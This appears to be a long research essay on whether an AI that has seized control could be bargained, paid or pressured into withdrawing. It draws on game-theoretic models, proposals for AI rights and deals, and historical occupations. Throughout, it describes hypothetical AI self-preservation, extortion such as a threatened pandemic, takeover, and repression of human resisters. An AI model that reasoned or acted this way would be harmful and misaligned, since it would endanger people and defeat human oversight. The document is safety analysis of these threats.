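People who can't push an AI's losses above its break-even cost could still make leaving more attractive. The AI in the earlier example values victory at 100 and exit at 20, and loses 5 a period to resistance. It stays because that loss is below its break-even cost of 7.1. It would leave if resisters did another 2.1 of damage in every period, or if people raised the value of its exit by about 14.5.

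The AI would be indifferent between these two changes, because losing an extra 2.1 a period until the resistance collapses is as bad for it as losing about 14.5 today. But the resisters may be unable to inflict the extra damage, and doing so could get many of them killed. A payment, by contrast, can leave both sides better off if the AI values what it receives more than people do. Idle chips, for instance, might be worth 14.5 to the AI and only 5 to their owners.

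### Barnett's argument for settlement

In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects AIs with goals of their own to appear before any AI is strong enough to take over the world. People could modify or delete such an AI at any time, so it would have reason to hide its goals, escape from its data centre or ask for legal freedom. Barnett favours granting some legal freedom, including rights to own property and make contracts. An AI that wanted only paperclips could then buy or manufacture them openly. Theft or violence would be a poor strategy, because people might catch the AI and switch it off.

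Barnett, commenting on Dung's *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, gives a more general reason to expect settlement, Fearon's point that both sides lose by fighting. Standard economic models predict settlement even among people who care nothing for strangers, so Barnett sees no reason why an AI with alien goals would be an exception. Barnett accepts that war with AIs is plausible but denies that it is the default outcome.

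In a reply to Barnett's 2024 essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that whatever the laws are, some AIs will gain by secretly breaking them. He imagines an AI that would profit from releasing a pandemic, even with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. By Fearon's logic, both sides would do better if people paid the AI not to release it. Byrnes calls this extortion, and points out that the same AI or another one could repeat the threat five minutes later and demand far more.

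Barnett mainly considers an AI of roughly human ability under a working legal system. An AI that already held a power grid by force would have much less to fear from the police. The argument for settling still applies as long as fighting would harm both sides, but something other than the courts would have to enforce the settlement.

### Contract and property rights

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model a version of Barnett's proposal as a game. If people and AIs leave each other alone, each side gets 3,000. If one side attacks and the other doesn't, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by attacking, no matter what the other does, so both attack and end up with less than they would have had at peace.

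Giving AIs a right not to be deleted would not reliably make peace worthwhile for both sides, because people lose whatever the AIs gain from it. For peace to be worthwhile, people who could otherwise exploit a peaceful AI would have to give up at least 1,000 and still have more than 3,000 left. They can do that if exploitation is worth 5,000 to them, but not if it is worth 3,999. A contract not to fight would also fail, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

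Salib and Goldstein instead propose that AIs should be able to make ordinary contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, a deal small enough for courts to enforce. In the model, each side gains 3 from every trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

That total leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only for extremely patient traders. With a discount factor of 0.95 per trade, an endless series of these trades is worth only 60. For the series to be worth 5,000, the discount factor would have to be at least 0.9994, or each trade would have to be worth 250 at the 0.95 discount factor. Whether trade prevents conflict therefore depends heavily on how much the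 AI gains from each trade compared with what it could seize.

Even when trade is worth more than attacking, each side will attack if it expects the other to. If an endless series of trades is worth 6,000, the AI should trade only when it thinks people are more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If the series is worth 10,000, that threshold falls to 17 per cent. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting these rights would help by showing AIs that people intend to trade.

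The prospect of trade could greatly raise the exit value of an AI that already held control. An income of 3 a period from trade is worth 60 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. It would raise the exit value in the first example from 20 to 80, which is above the 69 at which that AI would leave even without resistance. But this works only if the AI has to leave to get the income, so people would have to refuse to trade with it while it held control and be willing to trade with it after it withdrew.

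Rights would also give an AI something to lose. Salib and Goldstein point out that threats can't deter an AI that expects people to delete it anyway, but that people could fine an AI that owned property. Salib and Goldstein would make an AI's rights conditional on it not using its wealth to become more dangerous to people.

Salib and Goldstein accept that trade might stop protecting people if AI became powerful enough, but they think the AI would have to be extraordinarily powerful. Even an AI that was better than people at everything could gain by leaving some jobs to them and using its own computing power for something more valuable. Mohseni replies that this shows only that people would add something to the AI's output, and that for trade to protect them, what they add must be worth more than the resources they need. If human work raised the AI's output by 2 per cent but people needed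 10 per cent of all resources, the AI would do better without them.

### Growth caps and votes

Goldstein includes trade among several ways to make war less likely. Another is to prevent sudden shifts in power by limiting how quickly AI systems become more capable, and in particular by stopping them from improving other AI systems. After a withdrawal, this limit would reassure people that the AI wouldn't soon return much stronger. It would do little to reassure the AI, which would mainly fear the strength that people had regained.

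Goldstein proposes giving AI systems a territory and also letting them take part in politics, either as citizens of existing democracies or through a new democratic AI state. The reasoning behind political participation is that democracies almost never fight each other.

This pattern probably would not extend to a unitary AI. A thousand copies with the same goals would all vote the same way, so an election among them would restrain none of them. In a state they shared with people, they could win a majority by making more copies. But even a minority of seats in a parliament might help an AI that gave up control to block a law ordering its destruction, which would make withdrawal safer for it. Salib and Goldstein, though, think political rights are probably unnecessary.

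### Ways to make the promise believable

These benefits add to the exit value only if the AI expects people to keep providing them after regaining the power to stop. Several mechanisms might give it that confidence, but all depend on verification, which is difficult if one side is much cleverer than the other.

If people compensated the AI before it withdrew, it would not have to trust them to do so later. It would have to check that the compensation was real and that people couldn't take it back. They couldn't take back computing time it had already used, but an army could seize a data centre within its reach. People would then have to check that the AI had withdrawn, and an AI that could fool its inspectors might take the compensation and stay. Providing the compensation in instalments would limit people's loss, but the AI would have to trust them to provide the rest.

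Redwood Research notes that an AI might trust an offer less if it knows that people try to teach AI systems false facts. This would be a more serious problem for an AI that had already withdrawn and depended on people for its information, whereas an AI in control could check a payment with its own instruments.

A third party could act as guarantor by holding the payment or punishing whoever broke the agreement, as peacekeepers try to do after some civil wars. It would have to find out who had cheated and be able and willing to act. A clever AI might not need to defeat the guarantor if it could forge evidence that people had cheated first. Another AI could serve as guarantor and would be harder to fool, but Mohseni points out that people's safety would then depend on whether that AI cared about them.

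In a staged withdrawal, each side risks less at a time. An AI might hand back a tenth of a power grid each month and receive a tenth of the payment. Somebody would have to check that each part had changed hands and was worth as much as it seemed. If the AI understood the grid better than its engineers, it might return nine tenths of the equipment and keep the software that controlled the whole grid.

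The last stage is a further problem because neither side has a later instalment to lose by cheating. If both sides expect cheating in that stage, they have less reason to be honest in the one before it, and the agreement can fail stage by stage back to the first. Cooperation in Salib and Goldstein's trading game depends on having no fixed last round. A staged withdrawal would therefore be more stable if it led into a trading relationship that neither side expected to end.

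Each side could also leave something valuable within the other's reach, as rulers once did by exchanging hostages. Suppose people would gain 0.3 by breaking their promise, and the AI could retaliate against something worth 0.4 to them. If they thought the retaliation had an 80 per cent chance of succeeding, they would expect to lose 0.32, which is more than they would gain, so they should keep the promise.

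Goldstein doubts that an AI would have anything comparable to offer, because it may have no civilians or cities. One remedy, which Goldstein takes from the physicist Leo Szilard, is to publish "price lists" that match each human city with a computing cluster. People would have to verify that the AI needed the cluster and had no copy of what was on it. The AI could easily exaggerate the cluster's value, while it would know what a city was worth to people.

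Automatic penalties would not depend on anyone's willingness to retaliate. Salib and Goldstein mention a "dead hand" that would destroy resources an AI wanted if it took over, modelled on a Russian system for launching nuclear weapons even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. A retreating AI might want the reverse, a device that would shut down a power grid if people attacked its refuge. The device would have to distinguish an attack from an accident. If it had a 1 per cent chance of going off by mistake each year, it would have a 39 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 50 years. The cleverer side might also find a way to disarm it.

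Automatic commitments by both sides can clash too. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) describes AIs that commit to bargaining programs, which can adjust their demands based on what they learn about each other. If one AI still locks in a demand for 70 per cent of a resource and the other locks in a demand for 50 per cent, bargaining fails and each carries out its plan for that case, which could be to fight.

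### Promises to current AI systems

Redwood Research's 2025 proposal applies to AIs with at most a 1 per cent chance of gaining significant control of the future. A developer would donate money to a foundation whose trustees represented the AI's interests, and in return the AI would stop sabotaging safety research or reveal that it was misaligned. The AI could direct some of the spending once people had partly checked its cooperation, but most of the money would stay in escrow until they had better tools for judging what it had done. The foundation might also need to make sure someone stored the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, along with records of its actions.

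The AI would also need a reason to trust the foundation. If it thought it had only a 50 per cent chance of being paid, the developer would have to offer twice as much, but Redwood Research warns that an implausibly large offer is hard to believe. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* (Nardo, 2025) relies more on particular people keeping their word than on courts siding with an AI.

When Salib and Goldstein's article appeared in June 2026, the law still did not let AI systems make enforceable contracts, and their owners could delete them or take anything they earned. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* focuses on deals that a few developers, researchers or funders could start on their own, partly because its author thinks political support is likely to be weak.

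Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has made a more limited promise. In November 2025 it committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It repeated the commitment in January 2026, with an exception for extreme cases such as a legal requirement.

The value of preserved weights to an AI depends on whether anyone will run them. In the earlier example, a stored copy with a 10 per cent chance of revival was worth only 1.8. A credible promise that raised the chance to 60 per cent would make it worth about 10.8. That would add usefully to an exit worth 20, but it would not be enough to make an AI that was losing 5 a period leave. Anthropic's commitment concerns models it retires in the ordinary way, so an AI that had seized control would be unwise to count on it.

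### Whether payment makes things worse

The smallest reward that gets an AI to give up control would not encourage other AIs to seize control, though a larger one might. The AI that loses 5 a period leaves once its exit is worth just over 34.5, which is hardly more than it could expect by staying.

But people wouldn't know this figure and might offer far more to be safe. Suppose an attempt to seize control has a 40 per cent chance of success, and the AI loses 30 if it fails. If success is worth 34.5, the attempt loses 4.2 on average and a rational AI won't make it. If the AI knows that people will give 60 for a withdrawal, the same attempt gains 6 on average. Byrnes's worry about repeated extortion is therefore justified when people offer too much, as they probably would if they were frightened.

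The AI might also spend the payment on a second attempt to take control. Redwood Research would let an AI spend its money only on harmless things, but a clever enough AI could disguise a dangerous project as harmless. It would be safer to pay in a form with no military use, such as restoring coral reefs for an AI that valued them. Salib and Goldstein argue that a richer AI would also lose more by going to war. But the payment deters war only if it adds more to what the AI would lose than to what it could expect to win.

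Mohseni emphasizes that a settlement could also leave people worse off than they were before AI. Suppose people under occupation have 30 per cent of all resources and would have 60 per cent after a deal. They should accept the deal, even though they had everything before the AI existed. Mohseni's comparison is a good reason not to build an AI that could force such a choice, but it doesn't justify refusing the deal once the AI is in control.

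### Offers made before a seizure

Offering an AI good terms before it has seized anything reduces its incentive to seize control, because it would lose those terms by doing so. The terms can also be much less generous than those offered for a withdrawal. In the example where people would give the AI 60 to withdraw, the attempt is worth only 6 to it on average, so peaceful terms worth slightly more than 6 would be enough to prevent the attempt. If the AI's chance of success were 90 per cent, the attempt would be worth 51, so the peaceful terms would have to be worth more than 51.

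People could reward an AI both for never seizing control and for giving it up, as long as the first reward was larger. If the rewards were 40 and 35, an AI for which keeping control was worth 34.5 would have a reason to give it up. But even an AI that was certain to succeed would have no reason to seize control just to collect the smaller reward.

Mohseni's model of the transition to more powerful AI shows why people should negotiate while they can still halt it. Suppose halting would leave each side with 40. Continuing would produce 200 in total, but the AI would then be strong enough to limit people to 20. People would halt, and both sides would miss out on most of the possible gains. If the AI could commit in advance to leaving people 60, they would let the transition continue and the AI would get 140. Mohseni proves that when the AI can make such a commitment, people never halt a transition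 that could leave both sides better off.

After an AI seizes control, people can no longer halt anything. If talks fail, they get only what they can win by resisting, so the terms will reflect the AI's greater power. Negotiating earlier would let people design the enforcement while they could still refuse to go ahead. This wouldn't solve the problem of enforcement, because the commitment has to bind an AI that may later outthink whoever enforces it.

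Some deals are possible only while nobody knows who will end up in control. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that waiting for more information can make mutually beneficial agreements impossible. *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, a shorter post on the same argument, compares this to home insurance, which nobody will sell after lightning has struck the house.

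Suppose people and an AI each have an even chance of ending up with everything, and each values a share of resources at its square root, so that the first tenth matters more than the last. Without a deal, each side's expected value is 0.5. If they agree that the winner will leave the loser a tenth, it rises to about 0.63. Once one side has won, it would only lose resources under the agreement, so it would no longer sign. It would also be tempted to break an agreement it had already signed, so the two sides would have to set up enforcement while either could still lose.

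## Have undivided governments left costly campaigns?

The models so far describe what a single calculating actor would do, but they don't show whether any real actor has done it. The nearest human examples are governments that face no competitive elections and have few rivals able to overrule them. Egypt, the Soviet Union and Vietnam had such governments when they sent troops into weaker countries in the 1960s and 1970s, and all three eventually withdrew. Portugal's dictatorship, however, kept fighting in Africa until its own officers overthrew it.

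### Egypt in Yemen

In September 1962, army officers in North Yemen overthrew the country's new ruler, Muhammad al-Badr, and declared a republic. Al-Badr escaped and fought back with a coalition of tribes backed by Saudi Arabia. According to Orkaby, a desperate appeal from the republicans brought the first Egyptian troops to Yemen. In *Nasser's Gamble*, Ferris describes the intervention as Egyptian president Gamal Abdel Nasser's attempt to export his revolution. Egypt expected to be in Yemen for weeks, but its troops stayed for more than five years.

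Egypt's force in Yemen grew to as many as 70,000 soldiers, but its better equipment did not bring decisive victories over guerrillas, according to E-International Relations' *Nasser's Ideology vs Practice*. The Arabist, a blog, cites an estimate that in little over a year Egypt lost about a tenth of the troops it had sent. Keeping troops there cost a million dollars a day, according to ADST, an American archive of diplomats' recollections. At that rate, five years would cost about $1.8 billion.

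Nasser came close to leaving Yemen in 1965, when he agreed with Saudi Arabia to bring his troops home within about ten months. In February 1966, Britain announced that it would give up its base in neighbouring Aden by 1968. Nasser decided to stay, and pulled his forces back to a smaller area. A calculating actor could well have done the same, because Britain's announcement raised the value of still being in Yemen two years later, and the smaller area was easier to hold in the meantime.

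In June 1967 Israel defeated Egypt in six days and took the Sinai peninsula. Some 60,000 Egyptian soldiers were in Yemen at the time, which many people believe contributed to the defeat. Ferris argues that the Yemen war also drove Egypt's rulers into the mistakes that led to the war with Israel. At a summit in Khartoum that summer, Nasser agreed to withdraw from Yemen and had to ask the Saudis for financial aid. The last troops left before the end of the year.

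The stopping rule fits this ending well. Egypt needed the troops far more at home once Israeli forces had reached the Suez Canal. Leaving was also more attractive, because Saudi Arabia, which had been financing Egypt's enemies in Yemen, would now help to pay Egypt's bills. But Nasser had kept his troops in Yemen at a cost of a million dollars a day, and he withdrew them only after Israel defeated Egypt.

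Nasser both started the war and ended it, so Egypt didn't need a new leader to withdraw. But it did lose a powerful faction, led by Field Marshal Abdel Hakim Amer, who had run the army almost as his own and whom Nasser could not easily overrule. Amer lost his post after the defeat in June and died before the last troops came home. Egypt's government was therefore less divided when it withdrew than it had been during most of the war, and it's hard to separate the effect of that change from the effect of the new military situation.

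### The Soviet Union in Afghanistan

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 to keep a friendly communist government in power. Gregory, in *Lenin's Brain*, reports that 620,000 Soviet troops served there over nine years, of whom almost 15,000 died and 54,000 were wounded. The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, ordered the invasion, and Gregory describes it as a group of ageing and ill leaders. Of the four who dominated the decision, three had died by the summer of 1985, and the fourth, Andrei Gromyko, was no longer foreign minister.

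Mikhail Gorbachev became party leader in March 1985. Documents published by the National Security Archive show that on 17 October that year the Politburo decided in principle to leave Afghanistan. Soviet leaders did not agree on a timetable until the autumn of 1987, and Gorbachev announced the withdrawal in February 1988. The last troops left on 15 February 1989, 40 months after the decision in principle.

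The basic stopping rule doesn't easily explain those 40 months. If an actor would be better off leaving and expects nothing to change, it should leave now. According to the New Statesman (2009), Gorbachev repeatedly announced a "firm decision" to pull out, then found a reason to delay because he feared for Soviet prestige. In spring 1986 he complained to the Politburo that the war might go on for another 20 years.

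Some of the delay may have been justified. It gave the Soviet Union time to build up the Afghan army and negotiate an agreement with Pakistan, and the government in Kabul survived until 1992. Prestige could also matter to an actor with no public to please, if withdrawing would make allies elsewhere doubt its protection. But these benefits seem unlikely to explain a delay of more than three years. A unitary AI would have no committee to persuade, so it might have left sooner after reaching the same conclusion.

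The war also hindered Gorbachev's other plans. He hoped to revive the Soviet economy, which would be easier if he could cut military spending and improve relations with the United States and China. These opportunity costs depended heavily on who was in charge. Leonid Brezhnev, who led the country in 1979, had no comparable programme for the war to obstruct. The change of leader may have mattered because it changed the government's goals, and not just because Gorbachev was free of blame for the invasion. An AI whose goals stayed fixed would have no equivalent to this change of leader.

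Even the Soviet dictatorship faced some public pressure at home. Gregory says the war brought a human rights movement to life and filled Soviet towns with disenchanted veterans. Citizens could not vote the Politburo out, but Gorbachev needed public support for his reforms.

### Vietnam in Cambodia

Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978 after repeated cross-border attacks by the Khmer Rouge, the communist movement that ruled the country. Vietnamese troops captured the capital within two weeks, and Vietnam installed a friendly government. The Khmer Rouge and other groups then fought on from camps along the Thai border, with Chinese help. China also invaded northern Vietnam for a month in 1979, so Vietnam had to keep a large army on that frontier while well over 100,000 of its troops occupied Cambodia.

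The occupation of Cambodia cut Vietnam off from most Western aid and trade and left it dependent on the Soviet Union. By 1986 prices were rising by several hundred per cent a year. That December the Communist Party began market reforms, which would work much better with foreign trade and investment. Meanwhile Gorbachev wanted better relations with China, which had named the occupation as one of the obstacles. The last Vietnamese troops left in September 1989.

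Vietnam's leadership changed during this period, but the government had already begun planning its exit. In August 1985 it said that its troops would leave by 1990. Le Duan, who had led the party at the time of the invasion, was still in charge and remained so until he died in July 1986. A promise to leave within five years was easy for him to make, and his successors had to carry it out. Still, Vietnam kept to the deadline, and its reasons look like the ones in the stopping rule: the campaign was expensive, the money and the trade were worth more elsewhere, and the government it had installed had a fair chance of surviving alone.

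### Portugal in Africa

Portugal fought independence movements in Angola from 1961, and soon afterwards in Guinea-Bissau and Mozambique. It was one of the poorest countries in western Europe, yet defence took around 40 per cent of government spending at the peak. Many young men emigrated to avoid conscription. In 1968 a stroke incapacitated António de Oliveira Salazar, the dictator who had begun the wars, but his successor, Marcelo Caetano, continued them. Portugal gave up its African colonies only after officers of the Armed Forces Movement overthrew Caetano in April 1974, and it had left all of them by the end of 1975.

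One possible explanation is that Portugal's rulers valued the empire more than it cost them. Angola had oil, diamonds and several hundred thousand settlers, and the regime's official view was that Portugal was a single nation spread over several continents. Guinea-Bissau was worth little in itself, but when its governor proposed a negotiated settlement in 1972, Caetano refused because a deal with one independence movement would have encouraged the other two. An AI that held several regions could reason the same way. If it valued one region at 5 but expected that conceding it would lead to the loss of others worth 30, keeping that region would be worth 35.

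The other explanation is that the people who decided to keep fighting weren't the ones who suffered from it. Junior officers served tour after tour in Africa, while ministers stayed in Lisbon. When the officers took power, they withdrew quickly. On this reading, Portugal kept fighting because its government was divided from its army, and a unitary AI that bore all the losses itself would have withdrawn earlier. The history fits both explanations, so Portugal isn't clear evidence against the reply about calculating actors. But it shows that a dictatorship can bear a very heavy burden for 13 years without changing course, even after a change of leader.

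| Campaign | Competing use of the resources | Leader when the government decided to go | Who governed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt in Yemen, 1962–67 | Defence against Israel | Nasser, who had begun the war | The republic Egypt had supported |
| Soviet Union in Afghanistan, 1979–89 | Economic reform, better relations with the US and China | Gorbachev, who had inherited the war | A Soviet-backed government, until 1992 |
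| Vietnam in Cambodia, 1978–89 | Economic reform, foreign trade | Le Duan set a deadline and his successors met it | The government Vietnam had installed |
| Portugal in Africa, 1961–74 | Development at home, ties with western Europe | None before the coup | Movements that had fought Portugal |

Four cases are too few to show how often undivided governments withdraw, especially since three of them are well known because the government did withdraw. It is easy to find governments that stayed. Indonesia's President Suharto, for instance, held East Timor from 1975 until he lost power in 1998, and Indonesia left the following year. But the cases do show that a government can abandon a costly campaign without an election, a free press or a vote in parliament. In Cochran's figures on interventions, most leaders who started a costly war never ended it short of victory, which suggests that Nasser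 was unusual.

### Whether democracies give up sooner

If voters were the main reason occupiers leave, democracies should lose more wars against insurgents than dictatorships do, and lose them faster. Many scholars thought they did, but Lyall (2010), in *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, points out that most of their studies looked only at democracies, so they couldn't compare democracies with dictatorships.

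Comparing the two groups directly can also mislead, because democracies have usually fought insurgents abroad, as occupiers by choice, while most autocracies have fought them at home. Suppose, for illustration, that occupiers lose 60 per cent of such wars and governments fighting at home lose 20 per cent, whatever their political system. If 80 per cent of the democracies' wars are abroad but only 20 per cent of the autocracies' wars are, democracies will lose 52 per cent of the time and autocracies 28 per cent. Democracy would then seem to make defeat much more likely, even though it had no effect.

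Lyall assembled data on insurgencies from 1800 to 2005 and compared democracies with autocracies that fought in similar circumstances, a method called matching. In this comparison, he found no relationship between democracy and a war's outcome or length.

Later research is more mixed. Some of it supports Lyall, in that domestic institutions don't seem to affect how insurgencies end once researchers account for the fact that certain institutions make insurgencies less likely to start. But countries that combine democratic procedures with broad political inclusion do seem to lose more often, possibly because they are less willing to be ruthless. Horowitz notes that the two most common findings on the length of civil wars are that authoritarian governments have shorter wars and that the type of government makes no significant difference.

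Neither finding fits the idea that governments without voters fight on forever. The findings are probably the best statistical support for the reply to the no-domestic-audience argument, but they are indirect. A study can fail to find a difference that exists. Autocracies also have audiences, such as the officers who overthrew Caetano. And most of the insurgencies they fought were at home, where a short war could mean that the government crushed its opponents quickly, an outcome that people living under an AI would not want.

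### Vetoes and profits

Democratic institutions can also make it harder to leave. In *Ending Empire*, Spruyt argues that institutions explain why some governments could give up territory more easily than others. In a fragmented political system, hard-liners have more opportunities to veto concessions to nationalists, which makes violent conflict more likely. Spruyt compares Britain, France and the Netherlands, then examines authoritarian Portugal and the break-up of the Soviet Union.

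Under the stopping rule, vetoes can prolong a war. Suppose a president would withdraw once the war cost 7 a period, the largest party in parliament at 9, and the army at 15. If each can block a withdrawal, the government leaves only when the cost reaches 15. A president who could decide alone would leave at 7. France fits this pattern, since it left Algeria under a new constitution that had greatly strengthened the presidency.

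Caetano, too, was a dictator with limited freedom. In 1962 he had suggested turning the empire into a federation, but once in power he faced a president who could dismiss him and who insisted on defending the colonies. A unitary AI would face no vetoes, but it would give up control sooner only if it was less stubborn than the hard-liners. An AI whose own break-even cost was 15 would stay as long as a government that had to wait for its army.

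Grossman and Iyigun (1997), in *Population Increase and the End of Colonialism*, explain decolonization without reference to domestic politics. In their model, the people of a colony divide their time between productive work and subversive activity, which includes anything that takes income away from the colonial power or its businesses. As the population grows, subversion becomes more rewarding, presumably because work pays less when more people compete for the same land and jobs. Eventually the colony costs the colonial power more than it brings in.

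Suppose a colony yields 10 a year in profits and costs 4 a year to police. Its population then doubles, which raises profits to 14 and the cost of policing to 16. The colonial power now loses 2 a year and should leave, even though its own politics haven't changed. An expected-value maximizer would make the same calculation. This calculation could explain the end of colonialism, but the timing alone doesn't prove that it does, because many other things changed in the same decades, including two world wars.

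Less encouragingly, Grossman and Iyigun also find that their model produces less subversion in colonies where a single employer dominates the labour market. When there are many employers, each gains by paying low wages, while others bear most of the cost of the resulting unrest. A single employer bears the full cost, so it has a reason to treat workers well enough to avoid unrest. A unitary AI that controlled an economy would be in the same position. It could weigh the effect of every wage, ration and curfew on resistance, with no settlers or private companies provoking revolts that it then had to put down. It would leave once control became unprofitable, but it might be very good at preventing that.

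### Making conquest pay

Liberman (1996) concludes in *Does Conquest Pay?* that conquerors can exploit industrial societies if they are ruthless enough to repress opposition and force people to collaborate. He disagrees with the common view that occupying a modern country is unprofitable because nationalism makes its people hard to rule and an advanced economy needs their cooperation. He studied the German occupations of Belgium and northern France in the First World War and of most of Europe in the Second, the Allied occupation of Germany's Ruhr region between the wars, the Japanese empire, and Soviet economic relations with Eastern Europe.

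Germany charged occupied France 20 million Reichsmarks a day for the expense of occupying it, far more than the occupation cost. Most people kept working because they had to eat. In terms of the stopping rule, ruthlessness increased the occupier's gain each period from the territory it controlled and lowered the cost of holding it. Germany left France because Allied armies drove it out, not because the occupation had become unprofitable.

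Conquest is less profitable when the fighting destroys what the conqueror wanted. In *Russia's Costly Conquest in Ukraine*, Kosenko and Liberman (2025) doubt that the war-torn regions under Russian occupation will become economic assets for Moscow. An AI that took over a power grid or a chip factory through the facility's software might capture it intact, leaving the AI better off than an army that had to shell its way in.

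### Repression as an alternative to leaving

The stopping rule compares staying with leaving, but an occupier whose costs are rising can also try to end the resistance by much harsher means. In the earlier example, victory is worth 100 to the AI, an exit is worth 20, and the resistance has a 10 per cent chance of collapsing each period. Suppose resistance now costs the AI 8 a period, above its break-even cost of 7.1. Staying on as before would be worth only about 14, so the AI would do better to leave.

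Now suppose that a campaign of repression would cost another 4 a period but double the chance of collapse to 20 per cent. The AI would lose 12 a period, but staying would be worth (20 − 12)/0.24, or about 33, so it would escalate instead of leaving. With these numbers, repression beats withdrawal whenever it raises the chance of collapse above about 16 per cent. If repression backfired and cut the chance to 5 per cent, withdrawal would be much better. So raising an AI's costs past the break-even point is not enough to make it leave if it can effectively repress its opponents.

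Governments do seem to make this kind of calculation. In *Draining the Sea*, Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay (2004) examined 147 wars between 1945 and 2000 to find out why some led to the intentional killing of large numbers of civilians. They found that mass killing was often a deliberate military strategy against guerrillas, who are hard to defeat directly and often depend on local people for food, shelter and information. It was significantly more likely in guerrilla wars than in other wars, and much more likely in those guerrilla wars where the guerrillas had strong active support from the population or seriously threatened the government.

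A resistance movement that could raise an AI's costs enough to make it withdraw would probably need wide support and would have to pose a real threat. Governments have most often turned to mass killing under those conditions, so trying to force an AI out this way could provoke mass killing instead.

Colonial powers targeted civilians even when they had parliaments at home. *Civilized Barbarism* (MacDonald 2023) compiled 193 cases of colonial war between 1816 and 2003 and found that three-quarters of the states involved targeted civilians, compared with less than a third of those in wars between states. They were more likely to do so when their opponents used guerrilla tactics. MacDonald notes that attacking civilians takes fewer resources than fighting an insurgency by clearing and holding territory.

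Some of the other causes that MacDonald identifies would not apply to an AI. Colonial powers were more brutal towards people they saw as racially different, and settlers competing for land and labour made the brutality worse. An AI need not have racial contempt or settlers. But an AI with nobody to deceive would also lack the restraint that audiences sometimes provided. Colonial officials described massacres as battles and claimed that executed prisoners had been shot while escaping, partly because people at home might object to the truth.

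Writers on counterinsurgency disagree about whether such methods work. Many believe that violence has to be selective, because attacking people who have done nothing drives them to support the rebels. Downes, in *Draining the Sea by Filling the Graves*, replies that some governments have defeated insurgencies with indiscriminate violence, and examines Britain's war against the Boers in South Africa from 1899 to 1902. The Boer fighters surrendered after Britain burned farms and moved civilians into camps, where some 28,000 Boers died, most of them children.

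An AI might not need to kill indiscriminately. Governments often attack whole villages because they can't tell which villagers are helping the rebels. An AI that could monitor everyone's phones and movements might identify the resisters and arrest or kill only them. Fewer people would die, but the resistance would be more likely to collapse, so the AI would be less likely to give up control. An AI that still depended on human labour would have another reason not to kill its workers.

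Human experience suggests that peaceful resistance would be less likely to provoke a massacre. Perkoski and Chenoweth (2017) find that nonviolent campaigns lower the odds of mass killing. One reason they give is that these campaigns threaten rulers' physical safety less, whereas violent campaigns may lead rulers to hold on to power whatever the consequences. This could apply to an AI that cared about its own survival. Their other reason is that soldiers ordered to attack unarmed civilians may refuse or change sides. People resisting an AI would not have this protection if its drones and robots all shared its goals.

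A government can also use repression and still withdraw later. The Soviet air force bombed Afghan villages so heavily that millions of people fled the country, and Egypt used poison gas in Yemen. Both governments eventually withdrew. For people living under an occupation, the harm done before the occupier decides whether to leave could matter more than the decision itself.

### A homeland to return to

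Egypt, the Soviet Union, Vietnam and Portugal each had a home country outside the territory they gave up. The Soviet Union was still a superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons when its troops left Afghanistan, and Nasser withdrew troops from Yemen partly to defend Egypt. An AI that had taken over the only places where it could run would be more like a government facing rebels in its own capital. Autocracies mostly fight insurgents at home, as Lyall points out, so much of the evidence on how they behave comes from governments with nowhere to withdraw to.

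A homeland also kept the occupier's economy out of the resistance's reach. Afghan guerrillas could ambush convoys, but they could do little to the factories in Russia that built the trucks. People resisting an AI might be able to attack the data centres and power lines it needed for everything else it did. An AI with no homeland would therefore gain less by leaving than the Soviet Union did, but it might also lose more by staying.

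The governments that withdrew also left allies behind, at least for a while, as the last column of the table shows. Moscow kept sending weapons and money to Kabul after its troops had left, so it gave up the occupation without immediately giving up its aims. An AI might similarly hand power to people who would continue some of its projects. Portugal had no friendly successors in Africa, and its rulers refused to leave even though none of their opponents could threaten Portugal itself.

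## Does the lack of a safe exit keep people fighting?

Portugal was safe whatever happened in Angola, but its rulers were not. The officers who overthrew Caetano let him go into exile in Brazil, where he died. Many deposed rulers fare worse. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans, 2008) reports that about 8 per cent of leaders who left office in a regular way, such as after an election, later suffered exile, prison or death. The figure was 80 per cent for those who lost office irregularly, for instance in a coup. A ruler who expects to die after losing power is the closest human counterpart to an AI that expects people to destroy it if it retreats. If such rulers keep fighting when others would stop, an AI might do the same.

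### Gambling for survival

Suppose a ruler is losing a war. Settling now would save 40 per cent of what the country is fighting for. Fighting on has a 10 per cent chance of saving all of it and would otherwise save nothing, so on average it would save only 10 per cent. The country should therefore settle.

The ruler values staying in power at 100 and death at 0. If rivals at home will kill the ruler after any defeat, large or small, settling is worth 0 and fighting on is worth 10, so the ruler fights on even without any taste for risk. If the ruler could settle and retire abroad, and valued that at 30, settling would be better.

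Fighting on becomes attractive to a ruler when a small defeat would be about as bad for them as a total one, because they then have little to lose by risking the total defeat. Harsh punishment doesn't prolong a war by itself. A ruler who faced death only after a total defeat would have a strong reason to settle early.

Fearon thought that leaders who prefer gambles to guaranteed shares were rare. *Risky but Rational* (Goemans and Fey, 2008) shows how a leader with no taste for risk could still choose to gamble. In its model, a leader cares only about staying in office, which requires the support of more than half of a group of people. The better the war goes, the more likely each person is to support the leader. Suppose the group has 200 people, and each one's chance of supporting the leader equals the country's share of the prize. By Goemans and Fey's formula, a guaranteed share of 0.3 gives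 the leader a 0.2 per cent chance of staying in office. A coin toss between shares of 0 and 0.6 has the same average but raises that chance to 46 per cent.

The same leader would be cautious if the war were going well. A guaranteed share of 0.7 gives a 99.8 per cent chance of staying in office, and a coin toss between 0.4 and 1 would cut that to 54 per cent. An AI has no supporters to satisfy, but it might have a similar threshold, such as the number of data centres it needs to survive an attack. It would have good reason to avoid risks, and perhaps to make concessions, if it were well above that threshold, but it might gamble if it were just below.

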